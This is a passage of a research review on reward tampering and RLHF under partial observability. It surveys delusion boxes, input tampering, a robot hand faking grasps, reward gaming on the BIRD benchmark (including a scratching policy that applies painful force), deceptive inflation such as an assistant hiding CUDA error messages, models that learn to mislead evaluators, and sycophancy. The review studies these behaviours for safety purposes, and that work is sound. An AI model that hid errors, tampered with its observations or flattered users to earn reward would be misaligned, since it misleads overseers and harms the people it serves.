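Here h is the history so far, q is the learned model, and the sum is over all possible histories of hidden states z. If a household robot built this way covered its lens, it would have a record of doing so. Its model would still contain the dirty floor, and the blank image would not increase its utility.

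One of Hibbard's two worked examples has a variable that keeps its value for four steps and then takes a new one at random. The agent scores 1 whenever its choice at one step matches the variable at the next. By watching the variable, it can be right on three steps out of four and half the time on the other, which averages 0.875. If it overwrites its own observations, it can no longer tell what the variable is and averages 0.5, so it leaves them alone. More generally, such an agent scores well only if it can estimate the hidden state accurately, which requires undistorted observations.

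The approach assumes that the designer already knows something about the world. Hibbard's agent spends a training period learning its model, then searches the model for whatever matches the designer's description. If the description is "John Smith is healthy", the agent must recognise both John Smith and health, and it may find no match. Hibbard also notes that two examples don't prove the result for a broad class of agents. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model has no reason to keep observing it.

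Letting the agent infer the goal from its rewards would remove the need to describe the goal, but it brings back the original problem. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) considers an idealised agent that receives a large reward because something in the world is satisfactory. The agent may conclude that the sending of the reward itself satisfied people, and no observation can refute this.

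### Tampering with the input

Everitt and colleagues treat the delusion box as a case of tampering with the input to a reward function. They define this tampering as changing the relationship between the agent's observations and the features that matter for the task, beyond the range the designer intended. A robot that tapes a picture over its camera lens is tampering, but one that turns its head is not, because designers expect head movements to change what the camera shows.

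In their example, an agent in a grid world sees only four nearby squares and earns reward for each diamond that its latest view shows in a goal area. One square adds a fake diamond to the view, which stays there as the agent moves. The agent earns most by filling its view with fakes and then walking to the goal area, without moving a real diamond.

Everitt and colleagues represent this as a causal chain in which the agent's action affects how it observes the world, which affects the observation and then the reward. This chain means a standard agent may have an incentive to tamper with its observations, though diagrams like this can only rule out an incentive and can't prove one exists. An agent that steers by the same camera that determines its reward has some reason to keep the picture accurate. If a separate sensor determines the reward, the agent can tamper with that sensor without making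 it harder to steer.

The first of two possible remedies is a reward function that depends on the whole history of actions and observations. In the grid world, it could give reward only if the agent steps up, moves right and stops, which pushes the real diamond into place. This avoids tampering whenever some fixed policy reliably does the task, but a designer who can write out that policy hardly needs to train an agent.

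The second remedy, which develops Hibbard's idea, bases the reward on the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. The agent might then gain by changing how it forms beliefs, so it has to evaluate its plans with its current predictive model. Everitt and colleagues show that this removes the incentive to alter the model, provided that the reward function stays fixed and the model has no direct effect on the outside world. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly. The observations must at least sometimes reveal progress on the task, because beliefs can't contain more information than the history they summarise. If the dirt behind the sofa never affects any observation, neither remedy can make the reward depend on it.

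### From a robot hand to a patient's arm

The best-known example comes from the early work on learning from human comparisons by Christiano and colleagues. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. Instead, it learned to put its hand in the camera's line of sight, in front of the object, which looked like a grasp on video. To the people comparing the video clips, the two situations looked alike. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. (Ratings also depend on what people assume about the parts they can't see, which the next section models formally.)

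*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (October 2026) presents BIRD, a benchmark comparing eight methods for automating the cycle in which a designer writes a reward, trains a policy on it, examines the behaviour and revises the reward. The language model Claude Opus 5 wrote all the rewards as Python functions, using a task description and information about the simulator but without seeing the reward that came with each benchmark. With one exception, each search ran for five rounds of eight rewards and trained a policy on each reward, for a total of 40 policies.

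The methods differed in how they picked the best reward. Most used the benchmark's own reward or success measure, which a simulator can compute from the true state. Two methods, RDA and ERA-U, instead had Claude Opus 5 judge how far the policy had completed the task from 20 frames spread over a run. RDA showed it only the frames, while ERA-U also gave it information about the simulated states. Judging this way could work well, as ERA-U ranked second overall across 21 simulated tasks. RDA was less consistent on assistive care and humanoid movement.

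Two of the paper's authors rated 257 clips of trained policies to check whether high scores reflected the intended behaviour. They rated *completion* (whether the robot achieved the task) and *naturalness* (whether it did so in the way they expected) on five-point scales. They didn't know which method produced each clip, but they knew the purpose of the study. The table compares their completion ratings with the benchmark scores, both rescaled from 0 to 1. The correlation is between rankings.

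| Benchmark | Clips | Tasks | Mean benchmark score | Mean human rating | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-World (arm moving objects) | 79 | 10 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.60 to 0.89 |
| Gym MuJoCo (simple moving bodies) | 41 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| Assistax (care for a patient) | 70 | 5 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.00 to 0.76 |
| HumanoidBench (walking and crawling) | 67 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.04 to 0.47 |

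The paper suggests that the correlations are low because success on these tasks depends on things that are hard to judge by eye, such as contact force or the speed of a robot with a poor gait. The averages suggest different causes in the two weakest cases, Assistax and HumanoidBench. The Assistax gap looks mostly like a problem with the observations. People gave higher marks than the benchmark, often because the camera was too far away to show whether the tool had touched its target. The HumanoidBench gap looks mostly like a problem with a reward computed from the state. People could see that the robot was not really walking and gave much lower marks than the benchmark, which rewarded posture, forward speed and low effort.

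One Assistax policy, trained to scratch a simulated patient's itch, earned at least 75% of the benchmark reward. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. It earned this reward even though the simulator calculates contact force, which people can't measure from a video, and the benchmark's reward includes terms for it. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to represent human preferences.

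On HumanoidBench, 9 of the 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place. Both earned a comparable reward, so the problem did not come only from training. These results show that a robot can score well on HumanoidBench without walking or crawling as a person would. The nine policies do not show that higher scores bring stranger movement, because 70 of the 73 naturalness ratings on the benchmark were at the very bottom of the scale.

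The human study was small, with 300 usable annotations including 18 repeat ratings. Both raters judged completion on only 24 of the same clips, and their ratings correlated at 0.83. They both judged naturalness on 17 clips, with a correlation of 0.54. The interval for Assistax runs from no correlation to a strong one, and HumanoidBench has only two tasks. The ordering of the four benchmarks is therefore tentative. The examples of the scratching policy and the backwards hop depend much less on sample size, since each is a single case that anyone can inspect.

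The video judge was least accurate on high-scoring policies, where its completion ratings differed from the benchmark score by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. These policies matter most because a method that relies on such a judge has to choose among them as its search improves.

### What more sensors can fix

A natural fix is to add sensors, which works when the new sensor distinguishes good states from bad ones and the old sensors did not, as the white lines did for the robot hand. Bedi measured the benefit by training detectors to find the failures that had passed the robot's own check. A detector using joint motion found 97% of the failed cube transfers but only 65% of the failed peg insertions. A detector using a camera image of the final state found 94% of the failed peg insertions.

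The study covered two simulated tasks, with 150 test episodes each. Bedi added no sensor noise, and warns that real noise would probably hide the tiny differences in joint motion, which would strengthen the case for a camera. The robot also followed a fixed script, so no training pushed it towards failures that the detectors would miss.

A camera on the ceiling would show the household robot covering its own camera, so doing that would no longer earn reward. But a robot optimised for reward can still earn all of it by pushing the dirt behind the sofa if neither camera covers that space.

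Roger and colleagues built a dataset around the same difficulty. Each example is a short program in which a vault starts with a diamond inside, and three measurements check the shine, hardness and name of the vault's contents. In one example, a thief swaps the diamond for a rock that is just as hard, and other code overwrites the shine and name checks, so all three measurements still come out positive. Because the researchers wrote these examples by hand, the examples show that several sensors can fail together, but not how often a trained system would cause this. The researchers' detection techniques beat simple baselines on most of their four datasets, though considerable room for improvement remained.

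Extra sensors may still help deter tampering by making it harder. A penalty of 0.1 per use was enough to deter it in Metoyer's grid world, where the agent had only one way to tamper and gained little from it. An agent that could gain more would need a larger penalty.

Sensors also don't help if the evaluator misreads their output. *RoboReward* (2026) reports mistakes by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics. The model gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it belonged, and two out of five to a robot that had successfully opened a drawer.

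A force sensor would help a judge evaluating the scratching policy from video, because no camera angle can show how much force is applied. The BIRD paper recommends giving video judges such measurements. The benchmark's reward already included the force, so its designers would instead have to change how much weight the reward gives to painful amounts.

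## Feedback based on what the evaluator believes happened

A person who rates a robot's work from a camera image also forms an opinion about what the image doesn't show. If the camera can't see behind the sofa, one owner may assume that a robot that cleaned the visible floor cleaned there too, while another suspects that it pushed the dirt there. They rate the same image differently, so a robot trained on their ratings learns from their assumptions as well as from the image.

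Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put this problem into the mathematics of RLHF. Earlier analyses assumed that the evaluator sees everything. In that case, unlimited comparisons determine the return of every possible run up to a constant, which is enough to identify the best policy. Lang and colleagues asked what training learns when the evaluator sees only part of a run and fills in the rest. A typical case is a software assistant that runs commands in the background while its user sees and rates only a summary. (Evaluators can also be wrong about which steps lead to a goal, which is the subject of the next section.)

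### How a belief ends up in the reward

Here, s is a run, meaning the sequence of states from start to finish, and G(s) is its true return. The model has four steps.

1. An observation function O turns the run into what the evaluator sees, o = O(s). The main results assume that the same run always produces the same observations, though different runs may look alike.
2. The evaluator forms a belief. B(s | o) is the probability they give to run s after seeing o. The *belief matrix* B has a row for each possible o and a column for each run, and every row sums to 1.
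3. The evaluator works out the return they expect from each run they are shown, which is (B·G)(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s), summed over all runs.
4. The evaluator compares two runs using those expected returns:

P(o preferred to o′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × [(B·G)(o) − (B·G)(o′)]))

This is the logistic formula that Christiano and colleagues used, with expected returns in place of actual ones. The number β sets how reliably the evaluator picks the run they think is better.

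Standard RLHF doesn't know about steps 1 to 3. It assumes that the choices came from the actual returns, G(s) and G(s′). To recover the difference between two returns, it takes the logarithm of the odds that one run beats the other and divides by β. But the evaluator's choices contain only the difference between (B·G)(O(s)) and (B·G)(O(s′)). If the learner holds s′ fixed and compares every other run with it, it therefore arrives at

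G_obs(s) = (B·G)(O(s))

plus a constant that makes no difference to the policy. Training then maximises J_obs(π), the average of G_obs over the runs that policy π produces, instead of the true average return J(π). In other words, it looks for the policy whose runs look best to the evaluator.

The model's evaluator calculates expected returns over every possible run, which real people don't do. Lang and colleagues expect practical problems to be at least as bad as those in their model. They also leave out systems that report on their own work, such as an AI that manages someone's savings and assures them that the balance is growing.

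### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Two quantities measure how far the evaluator's estimate of a run is off:

- The *overestimation error* is E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s)).
- The *underestimation error* is E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s)).

At most one of them is above zero for any given run. Averaging them over the runs a policy produces gives Ē⁺(π) and Ē⁻(π).

A policy shows *deceptive inflation*, relative to some reference policy, if it has a higher average overestimation error and a higher J_obs, meaning that it makes the evaluator too optimistic and scores better in training. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error but also a lower true return, meaning that the evaluator undervalues its behavior less but the behavior is worse. Lang and colleagues give the example of a doctoral student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student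 could cover last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest to plan. If the student spends the full hour on last week's work, the adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to plan.

The central theorem connects these definitions to RLHF. It assumes that observations are deterministic. Let π\* be a policy that is best by true return but not by J_obs, and let π_obs be best by J_obs but not by true return. Then, relative to π\*, π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

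The proof needs only a little arithmetic. For every run, E⁺ − E⁻ equals G_obs − G, so for every policy

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π)

The right-hand side is how much better a policy looks than it is. It is larger for π_obs than for π\*, because π_obs has the higher J_obs and the lower J. The left-hand side must therefore be larger too, which requires more overestimation or less underestimation. More overestimation with a higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and less underestimation with a lower J is overjustification.

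Under the theorem, RLHF still finds the best policy when evaluators miss something, as long as that policy also looks best to them. Evaluators can also overestimate a good policy. In one of the paper's small examples, the evaluator overrates the chosen action because it looks like a better one, but it is still the best action available.

### Hiding a failed installation

Lang and colleagues give an example in which an assistant installs graphics drivers and may then install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running general computations on graphics chips. The evaluator sees only the log. After installing the drivers, the assistant can stop, install CUDA normally, or install it with a standard command suffix that discards error messages.

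Installing the drivers adds 1 to the return, and installing CUDA adds 10 more. A failed CUDA installation subtracts 5, and hiding the failure subtracts a further r because the user dislikes concealment. Suppose r is 1 and the CUDA installation works half the time. A hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. Let h be the probability the evaluator gives to a hidden failure when the log doesn't mention CUDA. When h is 50%, the returns are as follows.

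| After the drivers | Log entry for CUDA | True return | Return the evaluator expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA fails openly | Error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the error is hidden | None | −5 | −2 |
| The assistant stops | None | 1 | −2 |

The −2 is the average of −5 and 1, the values of the two outcomes the evaluator considers possible. A hidden failure is the worst outcome in the table, but it looks better to the evaluator than an open one.

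Installing CUDA openly has a true average return of 3.5, which is also how it appears to the evaluator. Installing it with errors hidden has a true average return of 3 but appears to the evaluator to have 4.5, so RLHF learns to hide errors. This is deceptive inflation because the average overestimation is 1.5 when errors are hidden and zero for the open installation.

More suspicion would change the result. A log with no CUDA entry looks like 1 − h(5 + r), and an open failure looks like −4, so hiding errors pays as long as

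h < 5/(5 + r)

When r is 1, the learned behaviour switches to open installation once suspicion passes five-sixths, or about 83%. When the user dislikes concealment more and r is 5, it switches at 50%. Lang and colleagues trained learners on a simulated evaluator's choices while varying both r and the level of suspicion, and the behaviour switched exactly where the formula predicts.

Making evaluators more suspicious can replace hidden errors with a different failure. Suppose CUDA has only a 10% chance of installing. The best policy is then to stop after the drivers, for a return of 1, because trying openly averages −2.5. An evaluator who thinks there is a 90% chance that silence after the drivers is a cover-up values that silence at −4.4. RLHF then trains the assistant to attempt the installation openly, despite the poor odds, because doing so shows that it isn't hiding anything. This is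 overjustification. If suspicion is below five-sixths, RLHF trains the assistant to hide errors again. Whenever the chance of success is above zero but below a third, no level of suspicion makes RLHF train it to stop. When the installation fails, an assistant that hides its errors leaves the same log as one that stopped, and when it works, the log shows a success, so hiding errors always looks better on average than stopping.

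The evaluator errs by keeping the same suspicion after the assistant's behaviour has changed. If the assistant always hides errors, a log with no CUDA entry always means a hidden failure. An evaluator who knew this would have a suspicion of 100% and would score the policy at 3, its true value. Lang and colleagues prove the general result that J_obs equals J if the evaluator knows the exact policy and how the environment works, and reasons perfectly. People who rate a system during training can't know its policy this well, partly because training keeps changing it.

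Rating by some other rule wouldn't always help either. In another of the paper's examples, an agent has three actions, and no set of ratings leads it to action c, which is the best on average. Action c occasionally ends in a state that looks different from its usual result. Action b is worse than c but always ends in a state that looks like c's usual result, so the agent learns b if the evaluator prefers that appearance. Action a always produces the other appearance, so the agent learns a if the evaluator prefers that one.

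### Paying to be believed

In the paper's other installation example, the assistant installs Python and can then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. This time, a normal installation is logged only if it fails. A verbose option also logs success, but it produces a long log that the user would rather not see.

Compared with stopping after Python, a quiet success is worth 5, a verbose success 4 and a failure −1. If the installation works half the time, the quiet option averages 2 and the verbose one 1.5. The evaluator sees no NumPy entry in the log both when the assistant installs it quietly and when it doesn't try. If the evaluator assigns probability t to success after seeing such a log, they value stopping at 5t. When t is below 30%, RLHF trains the assistant to use the verbose option, which is worth 1 point less per success but lets the evaluator see that the installation worked.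 When t is above 30%, RLHF trains it to stop after Python and get credit for an installation that never happened. RLHF never trains it to install quietly, which is the best option, because stopping produces the same clean log without the risk of a visible error.

The names of the two failures don't fit every case well. With trust at 90%, stopping counts as both deceptive inflation and overjustification, although the assistant has justified nothing. The evaluator would have slightly undervalued a quiet installation. Stopping removes that underestimate and lowers the true return, which is all the definition of overjustification requires.

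### Exploiting a false belief without intending to

In ordinary speech, deception usually implies intent. Lang and colleagues note that other researchers include intent in the definition, but they use a broader account, in which a system deceives if it systematically produces false beliefs while pursuing something other than the truth. Their definitions refer only to returns and estimation errors, so the theorem applies whether or not the system intends anything.

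In the experiment on the CUDA example, the learner uses the simulated evaluator's choices to fit one reward to each of seven states, then calculates the best policy for those rewards. It does not model the evaluator or what the evaluator believes. It hides errors because runs with hidden errors won more comparisons than runs with visible ones.

A more capable system could do the same thing deliberately, by predicting what the evaluator will believe and choosing its actions accordingly. The ratings alone aren't enough to tell the two cases apart, but the difference matters for the remedy. Checking for plans to mislead people would find nothing in a learner that has no such plans, whereas showing the evaluator the hidden error messages would remove its incentive to hide them.

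### Teaching the learner what the evaluator believes

Standard RLHF causes part of the problem by using the wrong model of the evaluator. If the learner knew the belief matrix, it could treat each rating as a judgement of what the evaluator thought had happened. For example, praise for a robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball would count as praise for grasping.

How much could such a learner work out? Lang and colleagues show that even with unlimited comparisons and an exactly correct B, a return function G̃ fits the evaluator's choices if and only if

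G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker B ∩ im Γ

Here c is a constant. The set ker B contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs, whatever the evaluator observes. The set im Γ contains the returns that can come from adding up rewards state by state. Their overlap, the *ambiguity*, consists of changes to the goal that would leave all of the evaluator's choices unchanged.

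The CUDA example has some ambiguity because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant used the suffix that discards errors. Suppose the evaluator thinks both cases are equally likely when they see a success. The learner could then add 4 to the value of a success with the suffix and subtract 4 from the value of one without it, without changing its predictions of the evaluator's choices. With these values, hiding errors has an average value of 5 and installing openly has an average value of 1.5, so the learner would hide errors even though its model of the evaluator is perfect.

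The NumPy example has no ambiguity. The evaluator can't tell a quiet success from stopping after Python, but the value of stopping can be worked out from other logs, such as those with visible failures. The value of a quiet success then follows from the ratings.

As a proof of concept, Lang and colleagues compared a standard learner with one given the evaluator's beliefs, in four cases with r set to 1.

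| Task | Chance of success | Evaluator's belief when the log is silent | Standard learner | Belief-aware learner | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% suspicion | Hides errors | Hides errors | Install openly |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% suspicion | Installs openly | Stops | Stop |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% trust | Stops | Installs quietly | Install quietly |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% trust | Installs verbosely | Installs quietly | Install quietly |

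The belief-aware learner found the best policy in three of the four cases, and the standard learner found it in none. Lang and colleagues acknowledge that one of the three successes was luck, because both CUDA cases leave the goal ambiguous. They also construct a case in which some of the goals that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF would. Modelling beliefs is therefore not guaranteed to improve on ordinary RLHF unless the ambiguity is small or the learner handles it cautiously.

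The learner also needs a way to obtain the evaluator's beliefs. When there is no ambiguity, a sufficiently small error in the assumed belief matrix causes only a small error in the inferred return. But the matrix has an entry for every combination of run and observation, so nobody could write it out for a realistic task, and people don't hold beliefs in that form.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore replaces whole runs with *features*, the higher-level properties the evaluator cares about. Each run has a true strength for each feature, and the evaluator forms a belief about that strength from what they observed. The rating is the sum of the believed strengths, each multiplied by how much the evaluator values that feature. The true return is the same sum with the true strengths.

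One of their examples concerns code, judged on vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. Suppose the evaluator values valid code at 3 and a vulnerability at −10. They miss a vulnerability in a valid program and rate the program 3. If they notice no vulnerabilities in the other programs they rate, the ratings don't show how they value vulnerabilities, and a goal that rewards vulnerabilities would fit the feedback as well as the true goal. Now suppose they also notice a vulnerability in another valid program and rate that program −7. A learner that is given the evaluator's beliefs about each program can infer that a vulnerability is worth −10 and correct the first program's value from 3 to −7. Missing a feature in one program does no harm as long as the evaluator judges that feature correctly in another.

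Lang and Forré also relax the requirement for an exact belief model. They say that one belief model *covers* another if it can reproduce every combination of true returns and ratings that the other could generate. A learner can use a covering model in place of the evaluator's real one. If the covering model leaves no ambiguity, any goal that fits the ratings under it gives the correct returns. But a covering model has at least as much ambiguity as the real one. They propose building such models from large pretrained AI models, whose internal features might combine to represent human concepts.

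The work is theoretical, and it makes the demanding assumption that the learner can reliably recognise what the evaluator missed. To correct the rating of the first program, for example, the learner has to know that the program has a security hole. The method only works out how much the evaluator would have minded had they known.

### Wrong answers that people approved

In the best-known experiment on this problem with real evaluators, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models, with about 7 billion parameters, on two tasks. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem.

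For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. For programming, the reward was passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because a pilot study found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

They then recruited 35 experienced readers and 10 student programmers. The readers had three minutes per question and could see the passage, and the programmers had ten minutes per program and could run tests. Participants earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. The false approval rates below cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

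| Task and training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers approved, before → after | Evaluators' overall error, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

After RLHF, evaluators approved more answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct. The models already invented evidence before RLHF, but afterwards the inventions were more convincing, with plausible statistics and more consistent arguments. Incorrect programs became harder to read, and some passed every test the evaluators wrote. The programmers evaluating the code didn't put in less effort, since they spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds on average, compared with 540).

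Wen and colleagues call the effect unintended, meaning that the developers didn't intend it. They also tried a detection method that had been almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a trigger. It did little better than guessing on their own programming model. This fits the distinction between exploiting a belief and setting out to deceive, though the detector's failure doesn't show which the model was doing.

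In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to the experiment. They examined its code and found that the question-answering model had little chance to learn to answer correctly. Training cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of them no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models were never given the passages, so they could reward only arguments that sounded good. The original study's first author replied that the human judges in earlier work hadn't seen the full story either. Those judges had other aids, though.

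Chandna and colleagues re-ran the version with the general reward, using a newer model and giving both the model and the reward model the full passages. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. With the newer model and shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study, the version with the task-specific reward, or the programming experiment, where they found that the problem descriptions had been cut less severely.

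The human results still show that people under time pressure approve more wrong answers from a model trained to sound right. They are weak evidence about how often ordinary RLHF produces such a model, since a developer would normally make sure the model could learn the correct answer. The re-run suggests that training may do little to favour persuasion if the model can learn to answer correctly and the reward distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones.

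### Agreeing with the user

*Sycophancy* is the tendency of a language model to endorse what a user believes even when it is false or unwise. It can directly exploit an evaluator's false belief, because the evaluator will mistake agreement for accuracy. An evaluator might also prefer agreement they know is wrong because it is more pleasant to read. A comparison records the same choice in both cases, although only the first involves a mistaken belief.

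Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on such preferences makes a model more sycophantic. They analyse an idealised form of RLHF that penalises moving away from the base model. Training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(k × reward), where k is the strength of the optimisation, then rescales the probabilities so they sum to 1. Suppose a base model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time and corrects it otherwise, and the reward model gives agreement 1 and correction 0. Agreement then rises to 40% with k at 1 and to 65% with k at 2.

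Under weak optimisation, only the average rewards matter. Sycophancy increases if agreeing replies score higher on average than corrections. Under strong optimisation, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreeing replies then average only 0.5, and light training with k at 0.1 reduces their share slightly, from 20% to 19%. With k at 1, their share instead rises to 59%, because stronger training heavily favours the few agreeing replies that score 5. A developer who checked only the average scores, or only the early stages of training, would expect sycophancy to fall.

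If the base model almost never agrees with a particular false claim, moderate training has little agreement to amplify. Shapira and colleagues found that rewards favouring agreement were common and shifted behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also derived a penalty on agreement that keeps sycophancy from rising above the base model's level while changing the trained policy as little as possible. The penalty isn't designed to remove sycophancy that was there before RLHF.

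In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT, because the update had made it sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues, OpenAI attributes regressions of this kind to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals in training. This diagnosis does not come from a controlled experiment, but it matches the mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe.

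Chandna and colleagues also accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, and attribute this to training on feedback from users. They distinguish user feedback from feedback by annotators, whom developers recruit to judge replies. Users rate answers to their own questions, often about things they already have a view on. An annotator judging someone else's conversation has less reason to prefer a reply that says the user was right.

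### Rating after the consequences are known

When people rate what they expect to happen, another remedy is to delay their feedback until they know more. *RLHS* (2025) proposes a version of RLHF in which evaluators see simulated consequences of an AI system's advice before they rate it. In three simulated consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, this led to better outcomes for users than training on immediate feedback, while satisfaction stayed high. The method uses simulation because real consequences may take too long to arrive. According to the paper, a simple simulation may not capture processes with many stages, where the effects of advice are hard to trace.

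In Lang and colleagues' model, hindsight gives the evaluator a more informative observation, and how much that helps depends on what it reveals. A user who tries to run a program that needs NumPy will soon discover whether the assistant installed it. An assistant that stopped after Python would no longer get credit for installing NumPy quietly, and one that did install it would not need the verbose log. The CUDA user would discover only that CUDA is missing, and would still need to see the error message to tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or failed and hid the error.

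## Rewards that treat a means as the end

An evaluator who sees everything a system did may still judge it by what they expect to happen next. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, imagine an AI assistant that learns what Alice likes by watching her choices. When Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, the assistant can't tell from that choice whether she enjoys vegetables more or dislikes them and eats them for her health. In the first case it should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream.

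If Alice eats vegetables for her health, health is her terminal goal and vegetables are instrumental. An assistant that records vegetables as something she wants for their own sake has turned her belief about nutrition into part of her goal. It will keep serving them even if she is wrong about nutrition or something else would be better for her.

Marklund and colleagues attach two numbers to each state. The *reward* r(s) is what the state is worth in itself. The *value* V\*(s) reflects what follows from that state under the best policy. They score policies by average reward per step over an endless run, so V\* adds up how far the rewards from s onwards exceed or fall short of the best possible average. A proxy reward r̂ *conflates* reward and value if, apart from its scale and an added constant,

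r̂ = (1 − β)r + βV\*

The number β is the *degree of conflation*. It lies above 0 and goes up to 1, where the proxy is pure value.

### A three-state example

The household robot fits the paper's abstract example. In the *common state*, the robot waits beside a clean floor and receives a reward of 0. In the *instrumental state*, it holds the mop and receives −1. In the *terminal state*, it has just cleaned up a spill and receives M.

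The robot can move or stay. If it moves from the common state, it reaches the instrumental state with probability ε and otherwise remains where it is. If it moves from the instrumental state, it always reaches the terminal state, from which it always returns to the common state. It can stay in the common or instrumental state indefinitely.

Let M be 100 and ε be 0.01. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives 5 for holding the mop.

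| Policy | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Wait in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Complete the cycle | 105/102 = 1.03 | 99/102 = 0.97 |
| Stay in the instrumental state | 5 | −1 |

A robot trained on this proxy stands holding the mop forever, which is the worst policy available. The terminal state gives 20 times as much reward per step as holding the mop, but the robot cannot spend even 1% of its steps there.

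Any proxy reward above about 0.99 for holding the mop would have the same result. The proxy reward can also be expressed as a degree of conflation, β, by setting the value of the common state to 0. The instrumental state then has a value of 97.06, almost as high as the terminal state's 99.03, because the spill is about to be cleaned up. A proxy reward of 5 corresponds to a β of about 6%, and any β above about 2% makes the robot stay.

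Theorem 1 shows that, in this example, for any minimum degree of conflation, however small, every policy that maximises the proxy has an average true reward of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof works for any ε below a third of the minimum and any M above 9 divided by the square of the minimum. For a minimum of 6%, the proof guarantees the failure only when M exceeds 2,500, but it already occurs at M = 100.

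Marklund and colleagues identify two properties that make an environment this sensitive:

- Some states have a high reward, but the system cannot visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and the system can visit them often, but their reward is well below average.

They suggest that an AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder could face both. Therapists ask patients to resist a compulsion for about a minute, then for increasingly long periods. A reward learned from comparisons of therapy transcripts might be given for each short period of resistance. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the AI could earn the most by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely. A well-meaning provider would notice and fix this, but the system might then settle on some other instrumental goal.

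The therapist is hypothetical, and Theorem 1 applies only to the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues leave a more general theorem to future work. They also say their definition is probably too restrictive for real settings, where a learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value.

### How the error gets into a learned reward

The standard RLHF formula scores a clip by adding up the rewards inside it. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe two clips for which this seems wrong. In one, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the scrape incurs a penalty, so the formula gives the first clip a higher score, though most people would presumably prefer the second.

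Knox and colleagues then collected people's preferences between clips from a grid world. They compared the standard formula with one based on *regret*, which measures how far the actions in a clip fall short of the best ones. The regret formula predicted people's choices better and produced policies that better matched their interests.

In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), Marklund and Van Roy model the same tendency by adding the value of the last state to the rewards in the clip:

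score = r(s₀) + r(s₁) + … + r(s_T−1) + V(s_T)

They call this the *bootstrapped return*. Here V is whatever the person expects from the last state onwards, whether or not they are right.

Theorem 2 in the 2025 paper covers the case where people choose this way but the learner still uses the standard formula. It considers pairs of single-step clips that start from the same state, and it assumes unlimited data and enough pairs to link all the states. The reward of the shared starting state cancels out, so the person's choice depends only on the values of the two states reached. The learner wrongly treats those values as rewards, so the reward it learns is V plus a constant.

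In the three-state example, the learned rewards would be 0, 97.06 and 99.03. Holding the mop would then earn 97.06 a step and completing the cycle only 1.92. Theorem 3 shows that a reward learned this way from V\* always leads to the worst policy, provided that

M > (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²)

At ε = 0.01, M only has to exceed about 1.01. With longer clips, the standard method learns a mixture of reward and value.

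The person in Theorem 3 has seen everything and has no false beliefs, since V\* is the correct value of each state. This failure can therefore occur without a hidden error message or a mistaken theory of nutrition, though either would make it worse.

### Stuck at the top of a ladder

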